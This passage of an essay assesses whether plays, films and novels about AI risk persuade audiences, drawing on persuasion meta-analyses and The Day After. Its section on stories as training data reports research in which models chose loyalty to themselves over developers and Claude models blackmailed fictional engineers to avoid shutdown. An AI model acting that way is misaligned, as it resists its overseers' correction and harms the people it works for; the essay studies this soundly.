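In another experiment, 69 students reread the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half made an average of 4.1 circles, and the less absorbed half made 10.5. This fits the idea that absorption lowers the urge to argue back, but a reader who keeps noticing things that seem false will also find it hard to become absorbed. Green and Brock had tried to control absorption by telling some students to imagine themselves in the story and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. These instructions didn't work very well, partly because some of the students looking for difficult words became absorbed in the murder story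 anyway.

In a later experiment with 258 people and a different story, instructions to look for difficult words did reduce absorption, and they also weakened beliefs in line with the story. This is better evidence that absorption causes some of the persuasion, though looking for difficult words may also make people think less about what the story means.

### How large the effects are

Braddock and Dillard (2016) later pooled many experiments in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*. They found an average correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding beliefs that agreed with it. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, although only five studies measured behaviour.

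A correlation of 0.17 means that the two groups differ by about a third of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had received the story would hold the belief more strongly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a newer analysis that covers film, television, radio and podcasts, but not print. It combines 77 randomised comparisons involving 24,380 people in 12 countries. The table shows the average differences between people who were given a drama and people who were given nothing or something unrelated. The last column converts each average into the share of the comparison group that a typical audience member would score higher than, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

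| Outcome | Average effect, in standard deviations | Share overtaken (no effect = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 61% |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 62% |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 62% |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 58% |

These shifts are modest, but most campaigners would welcome them. If estimates of existential risk have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the example of the musical, the average effect on beliefs would be a shift of about eight points. The producers' hope of detecting a six-point shift therefore seems reasonable, perhaps even a little cautious.

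The effect may be smaller in an ordinary theatre. Rahmani and colleagues found that effects tended to be larger in laboratories and online than in everyday settings. If performing in a theatre halved the eight points to four, the producers would need about 610 people in each group instead of 272.

Few of the experiments resemble a play about misalignment. In the main comparison, 28 of the 63 studies dealt with health and 22 with prejudice against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Dramas worked especially well against prejudice, probably because they let audiences see life from another person's point of view. A play about AI involves no such group unless it is meant to create sympathy for the machine, as the San Francisco musical was.

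Rahmani and colleagues could not find a clear effect on how important people consider an issue, because too few studies measured it. That gap matters for AI safety groups because many Americans already worry about AI but rank extinction below its other dangers.

There is more reason to doubt the effect of novels. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found an average correlation of only 0.063, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Audio and video stories had significant effects, but printed ones didn't. However, a health message told as a story is very different from a 300-page thriller, so this result may not apply to novels.

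Rahmani and colleagues report that effects measured after a delay were about as large as those measured immediately, and that some lasted for months or even years. But researchers who follow up months later may have chosen longer or more powerful dramas to begin with, so this doesn't show that the effect of a single evening's drama lasts.

Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between a drama and a message with the same content but no story. The dramas did slightly better on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that more people, and different people, choose to watch them. If so, Max Harms's claim that people will read a thriller but not a technical paper has better support than his claim that readers argue less with a character.

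The choice between stories and statistics may also depend on the goal. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, another meta-analysis of health messages, links statistics more closely to beliefs and attitudes, and stories more closely to what people intend to do. A drama may therefore be more useful to a group that wants viewers to email their representatives than to one that wants them to understand misalignment.

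### *The Day After* and its viewers

ABC broadcast the film *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. It follows people around Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Its makers called it apolitical, but campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons got advance copies and organised viewing parties, vigils and interviews. Conservatives attacked it before they had seen it. Both sides expected it to change the public's mind.

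Researchers ran random national telephone surveys just before and after *The Day After* was broadcast. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report that the film didn't transform views of nuclear war or weapons. They also looked at messages to Congress, the White House, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, whose policies the campaigners opposed. Because the surveys were only hours apart, little other news could have affected the results, but respondents had no time to think about the film or discuss it.

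*'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) draws similar conclusions from the polls. Support for the freeze stayed the same, and according to *Time* magazine, one poll found that viewers became more supportive of Reagan's nuclear policies and thought war less likely. There were also few people left to persuade, since in some polls eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze by 1982. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) uses survey data to show that the expectation of nuclear war had peaked that year.

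A household survey found much larger changes, mainly because its questions were about other things. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The second time, nuclear war was more on people's minds. They put their chances of surviving one lower, and fewer wanted to survive one. They had less faith that they could help prevent a war, yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. This last change was strongest among people who had watched the film.

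Many of the other changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the public controversy contributed, which is plausible because the film got heavy news coverage. But other events that month, such as the dispute over new American missiles in Europe, could also have caused the change. Subtracting the change among non-viewers, as one would in a ticket lottery, would remove the influence of those events, but also any effect the film had through newspapers and conversations. The subtraction also wouldn't fully correct for self-selection.

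A 1986 study that Powell describes suggests how people can feel helpless and still intend to act. Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analysed surveys of American high-school seniors and found that frequent worry about nuclear war was unrelated to despair, meaning the belief that annihilation is likely and humanity probably won't survive. Students who worried more were more interested in politics, while those who despaired more were less interested. *The Day After* may have increased both worry and despair, and a survey that measures only how concerned people are would not separate the two.

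Overpeck describes two families whose reactions show why so many opinions about policy did not change. A television news programme followed the Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, and the Bartons, who supported the freeze. The Levys thought the film was propaganda meant to make Americans disarm, while the Bartons thought it was a slap in the face for complacent people. The families agreed on the film's message, but each kept its earlier opinion.

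In 1987 William Adams, who had worked on the telephone surveys, tested the effect of another political drama, the series *Amerika*. In it, Soviet occupation troops travel under a United Nations flag, which the UN's secretary-general was unhappy about. Before the series, 49% of Adams's sample thought the UN was doing a good job, and afterwards 50% did, according to the Washington think tank EPPC (1987).

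### Did it change Reagan's mind?

David Craig, a television producer and professor who wrote a book about *The Day After*, thinks the film made the world safer for a while because of its effect on President Reagan. Reagan asked to see it at Camp David a month before the broadcast, over his chief of staff's objections, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, connects Reagan's reaction with what historians call the Reagan Reversal, the president's turn from confronting the Soviet Union to negotiating with it.

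The scholar Beth Fischer also believes that Reagan changed his mind. According to *Reagan's Plan*, a Hoover Institution review of her work, she considered two other explanations, the 1984 election and pressure from moderate advisers, but found a personal conversion more convincing. But she credits the film together with two other events of that autumn, the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner and a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war. Her reviewer calls the policy change "alleged", so even the reversal is in dispute.

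The diary supports Craig less than the famous phrase suggests. In the longer extract that the podcast Angry Planet reproduces, Reagan concludes that America must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and to see that there is never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Shortly before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" to justify what his government was doing, according to War History Online's *The Movie ‘The Day After’ Put Ronald Reagan In Damage Control*. Straight after the film, his secretary of state, George Shultz, said on ABC that it showed why American policy was right.

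Overpeck finds "no immediately noticeable impact" on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed arms talks. He ordered faster research on his missile defence programme, but he had announced the programme eight months before the broadcast, and it was not what the freeze campaigners wanted.

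Other accounts fall in between. A contributor to the Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* counts the film as one of many influences, but thinks it would be an exaggeration to say it changed the course of the Cold War. He adds that Reagan became more conciliatory especially after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Television*, a review of Craig's book, gives the film, the freeze movement and the movement's huge 1982 rally part of the credit for the 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles.

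Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him, since he wrote it at the time and had no reason to flatter ABC, but it is poor evidence that the film changed what he did. After *WarGames*, Reagan at least ordered a review that he might not have ordered otherwise. No similar order for negotiations is known to have followed *The Day After*. The film may have made him more eager for talks that he would have pursued anyway once Moscow had a leader willing to hold them. Craig's case would be much stronger if private papers from before October 1983 showed that Reagan had no interest in such talks.

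### From nuclear war to AI

How far these results apply to AI depends partly on how much audiences already know. By 1983, Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for almost four decades, and in a poll two years earlier, three-quarters had expected a nuclear war within a few years. They already knew about the danger, though *The Day After* could make it more vivid. Misalignment is probably new to most people, so a good story has more to teach them. At Harvard, the people who had heard least about existential risk were those whose views shifted most.

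An unfamiliar danger is also harder to make believable. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion, and those who were more absorbed also found the story more realistic. Readers know what a reunion is like, but nobody knows what living with a superintelligence would be like, so a writer has to make every detail convincing without relying on readers' memories.

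Nuclear missiles also existed in 1983, some of them in Kansas, while the most dangerous AI systems are still hypothetical. This probably makes stories about AI less frightening. The OpenAI break-in has made the danger a little less hypothetical, and a dramatist could now start with a real event and imagine what a stronger system might do next. But audiences might then remember the hacking and forget the risk of extinction, much as Reagan took up the hacking in *WarGames* but not the AI.

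Politics could make the effects smaller. When people have already taken sides, as the Levys and Bartons had, they can interpret almost any film as supporting their own opinion. American liberals already worry much more than conservatives about AI ending humanity. If that gap keeps growing, conservatives could come to see a play about extinction as liberal, and may dismiss it or stay away. Campaigners who want to reach both sides would therefore do better to act soon.

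AI companies could do what Shultz did. A chief executive could praise a frightening film, agree that nobody should build such a machine carelessly, and argue that a careful company should therefore build it first. Worried viewers might then support the company the film-maker had hoped to slow down. A film-maker could make this harder by having a character give the same excuse and turn out to be wrong.

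Finally, most AI safety productions can't match the quality or publicity of *The Day After*. Green and Brock found that a bestseller and an anthologised classic absorbed students more than four less acclaimed stories, scoring around 70 to 75 against about 60. They compared only six stories, but the result is unsurprising. *The Day After* cost $7 million, more than 400 times what the Berlin musical had raised by June 2025, even before adjusting for inflation. The public row brought it tens of millions more viewers than anyone had expected. A musical that plays for a few nights can't count on a row, so nearly all its effect has to be on the people in the room.

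## What harm could this outreach do?

This kind of work could make the problem worse, though most people who make it worry that it will achieve nothing. In one well-known AI safety case, a warning may have made the problem worse.

### Inspiring people to build AI

A reader who learns that superintelligence could kill everyone also learns that it would be extraordinarily powerful and that someone might build it. Some readers will conclude that they should build it themselves before someone more careless does.

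In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches people across most mental tasks. Altman added that Yudkowsky had got many people like him interested in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

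Altman knows why he started OpenAI, so this is fairly good evidence. But he wrote it more than seven years after starting the company, apparently to needle a critic who blamed people like him for the coming end of humanity. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) supports part of the story, reporting that Yudkowsky strongly influenced the early AI investments of Peter Thiel, a technology investor. Yudkowsky also helped connect Thiel with DeepMind and had inspired one of its founders.

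Hagey adds that Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. Some of the people he inspired may therefore have been influenced by his early enthusiasm far more than by his later warnings. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a clearer case of a warning that backfired, because it was about the danger from the start.

How much harm this did depends on what would have happened otherwise. Yudkowsky considers the launch of OpenAI a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. If he is right, even a small share of the responsibility for it could outweigh a lot of good outreach. Others reply that somebody would have built such systems anyway, perhaps a bank or a technology giant with no interest in the danger, and that it's better to have founders who have at least read about it. Nobody can observe what would have happened. But even if the warnings only brought OpenAI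 forward by two years, they left people two years less to work on making AI safe.

A new musical is much less likely to have this effect. Around 2010 a single writer could introduce an investor to the idea of superintelligence, but investors in 2026 have all heard of it. The remaining risk is that a talented student discovers AI through a novel and goes to work for a company racing to build it. Open Philanthropy's survey of promising people included a few OpenAI employees, so some people who have heard the warnings do take these jobs.

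### Making the danger look silly

The team behind the Berlin musical told donors on Manifund that an unsuccessful show might damage the reputation of AI safety ideas. Its plans for reducing risk cover ticket sales, illness in the cast and a tight budget, but not reputation. The team's closest response to that concern is that experts in AI safety outreach had seen the preview and praised it highly, but they were probably the audience members least likely to leave thinking the danger was a joke.

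Comedy may help people think, as the San Francisco writers say, but an audience that laughs at a machine may also stop fearing it. In the Berlin show, the only character who sees the danger is a figure of fun, so the audience could learn to laugh at people who give warnings.

One small experiment suggests that the effect of humor depends on the audience. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a large analysis of frightening messages, includes a test by Yoon and Tinkman of humorous and serious advertisements, each in a milder and a more threatening version. Among people with low "past threat" (the analysis's term), the added threat made the humorous advertisement more persuasive, by 0.60 standard deviations, and the serious one less persuasive, by 0.28. Among people with high past threat, it made the humorous advertisement less persuasive, by 0.58, and the serious one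 more persuasive, by 0.62.

Each of these comparisons involved only 48 people, so the individual figures are rough, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be chance. If people respond to comedy about AI in the same way, a dark comedy would suit those who have never felt threatened by AI and could put off those who already do. That would be a reason to bring the Berlin recordings to audiences outside AI safety.

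Science fiction may do less damage to a cause's reputation than its critics fear. Carpenter found that the phrase "killer robots" did not reduce support for a campaign against autonomous weapons, although a phrase exposes people to much less science fiction than a full evening's show with singing robots.

### Fear with nothing to do

A "fear appeal" is a message that threatens people with harm unless they follow its advice. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with 27,372 people. Those who got a fear appeal ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to its advice, in their attitudes, intentions or behaviour, than those who got a milder message or none. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Raising the fear from moderate to high made no difference on average, though only 21 samples tested this.

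Telling people that they could act on the danger, or that acting would work, mattered more. The average effect was 0.43 for messages that also did this and 0.21 for those that didn't. Messages that asked for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, had about twice the effect of messages that asked for a lasting habit. Emailing a politician should therefore be an easier request than changing careers.

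*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two kinds of assurance, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of it made no detectable difference. The *Siliconversations* video assured viewers that they were capable of acting by promising a 17-second email. On this evidence, its maker might have got viewers to send even more emails by showing that politicians act on what they receive.

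This is hard to apply to extinction. Four-fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, and a vaccine protects the person who has it, whereas one spectator's email protects nobody unless many other people write too. Environmental campaigners face the same difficulty, and in the 11 comparisons on environmental topics the average effect was 0.06, which is close to zero. An honest dramatist therefore can't promise a frightened audience that its actions will work, though that would be the most useful thing to tell it. She can say that governments have limited dangerous technologies before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear missiles in 1987.

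The finding that fear appeals don't backfire also doesn't rule out fatalism, because the researchers measured whether people followed advice, not whether they despaired. After *The Day After* aired, for example, people felt more helpless but also readier to act. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both analyses, advises against relying on fear alone. She expects that teaching people the skills they need will usually do more, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). John Sherman, who came to a similar view from experience, told Transformer that the task is more to persuade people that they can make a difference than that superintelligence is bad.

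Researchers who compare averages would also miss the rare person who turns violent out of fear. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a man who, Transformer reports, had written online about existential risk. Transformer argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could have given anxious and angry people a way to act politically.

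No known evidence ties the attack to any play, film, game or novel made as outreach. The man had reportedly used an online name taken from *Dune*, a novel whose backstory includes a crusade against thinking machines, but that doesn't mean the book led him to do anything.

Transformer points out that climate activists have talked about existential stakes for decades without setting off the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. Alarm alone therefore doesn't seem to make many people violent. The climate movement also gave its supporters plenty of lawful things to do, which fits Transformer's argument, but nobody can tell from one attack whether better organising would have prevented it, since a man prepared to burn down a house might not have been satisfied with lawful activism.

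Campaigners can at least be careful about what they say. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. A playwright who gives a sympathetic character a speech like that runs the same risk, because people can share a clip of it without the rest of the play.

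### Stories as training data

Companies first train language models on text, much of it from the internet, and then train them to behave as helpful assistants. If the AIs in that text usually betray their makers, a model playing the part of an AI may do the same. Alex Turner, a researcher whom the Potter story reportedly drew into the field, wrote about this possibility in 2025, calling it "self-fulfilling misalignment". Publishing stories about murderous AIs could add to the problem.

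*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training several small models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most of the material about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. For one of these two models, the added documents showed AIs misbehaving in difficult situations, and for the other they showed AIs behaving well.

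The researchers then put each model in thousands of situations where it had to choose between a good action and a harmful one. In one situation, drawn from *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor has to choose whether to make the new system loyal to the developers or to the model itself. The table gives the share of harmful choices. The added documents covered situations like those in the middle column but not those in the last.

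| What the model read | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training on stories about bad AIs made the model behave worse, but only by six points, and only in situations that the stories had covered thousands of times. Good examples had a far larger effect. All four models then went through the same assistant training, after which the one trained on extra stories of misbehaviour made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has been trained on many examples of it. However, some models stayed worse when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training.

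Outreach would probably add far less text than the experiment did. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or about 41,000 novels of 100,000 words each. A token is a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. The 60 or so stories from the AI Fables contest and its retreat would total less than half a million tokens even if every writer had used the full 6,000 words, so the experiment used more than 11,000 times as much text. Commercial models are also trained on far more text than the small models in the experiment, which dilutes each story further. Reviews, arguments and video transcripts would multiply a famous work's share, but probably not by a factor of thousands.

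Removing the text about AI helped more than adding bad examples hurt, so the combined effect of everything people write about AI may matter. But the filter removed about 9% of the documents, including news and technical research, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction. The results are also provisional, because the models were far weaker than current ones, the researchers trained each version only once, and the models only picked between two answers, which is very different from acting in the world.

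Anthropic investigated why some of its Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, which it most likely learned from science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, and better after extra training on stories about admirable AIs. This evidence is indirect, because neither result shows that Claude would have behaved well if there had been no stories about dangerous AIs.

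Those admirable stories came to 14 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels, which human writers could produce. But Anthropic trained the model on them in concentrated form, whereas a story on the open internet is a tiny share of a model's training data. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about how Claude should behave cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. The company admits that its checks can't yet rule out catastrophic behaviour elsewhere.

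All this makes a poor case for asking novelists to stop writing about AIs that behave badly. AI companies choose their models' training data, and they can add good examples far more easily than the world's writers can agree to stop describing bad ones. The Hyperstition project has already collected hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, and Tice and colleagues used them in some of their experiments. In many of the helpful documents, the AI considers doing wrong and decides against it. A writer who is still uneasy could use that plot, though it would make a weaker warning for human readers.

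### Does a story bypass judgement?

Outreach that does none of this harm might still be wrong if it works by bypassing people's judgement. A playwright who relies on absorption to stop people arguing, as it seemed to do with Green and Brock's students, is exploiting a weakness in her audience, even if what she wants them to believe is true. An AI company could use the same technique to make people trust its products. The San Francisco writers call their show a Trojan horse and talk on Manifund of "sneaking in" important questions, which suggests they think audiences would turn those questions away if they were raised openly.

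One defence of using stories is that people can't weigh a danger they can't picture. Lecturers also choose striking examples and an urgent tone. But this only justifies using a story as an explanation of how something could happen, not as a reason to think it will.

Makers can answer more of the objection by telling the audience beforehand what they hope it will believe, and who paid. Doing so seems to reduce the persuasive effect only a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues include a 1983 experiment by Fukada with eight groups of women, four of which were warned that the frightening message to come was an attempt to persuade them. The message's effect averaged about 0.72 standard deviations in those four groups and 0.93 in the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Unfortunately, this may also mean that a warning does little to protect the audience.

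Discussion probably protects people better, because it gives them time to recover from the story and a chance to hear the other side. The Berlin team names discussion among its goals, and *Intelligence Rising* already ends with a debrief. But a panel of people who all agree with the play would only reinforce its message. The organisers would do better to invite someone like Lucy Bell, who thinks the attention to extinction is misplaced, and to let her speak first.

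Many spectators will leave before any discussion starts, so the programme should tell them which parts of the plot are speculation and what critics of the idea think. The San Francisco writers have described their aims quite openly to donors, and they could print the same paragraph in the programme for the audience.
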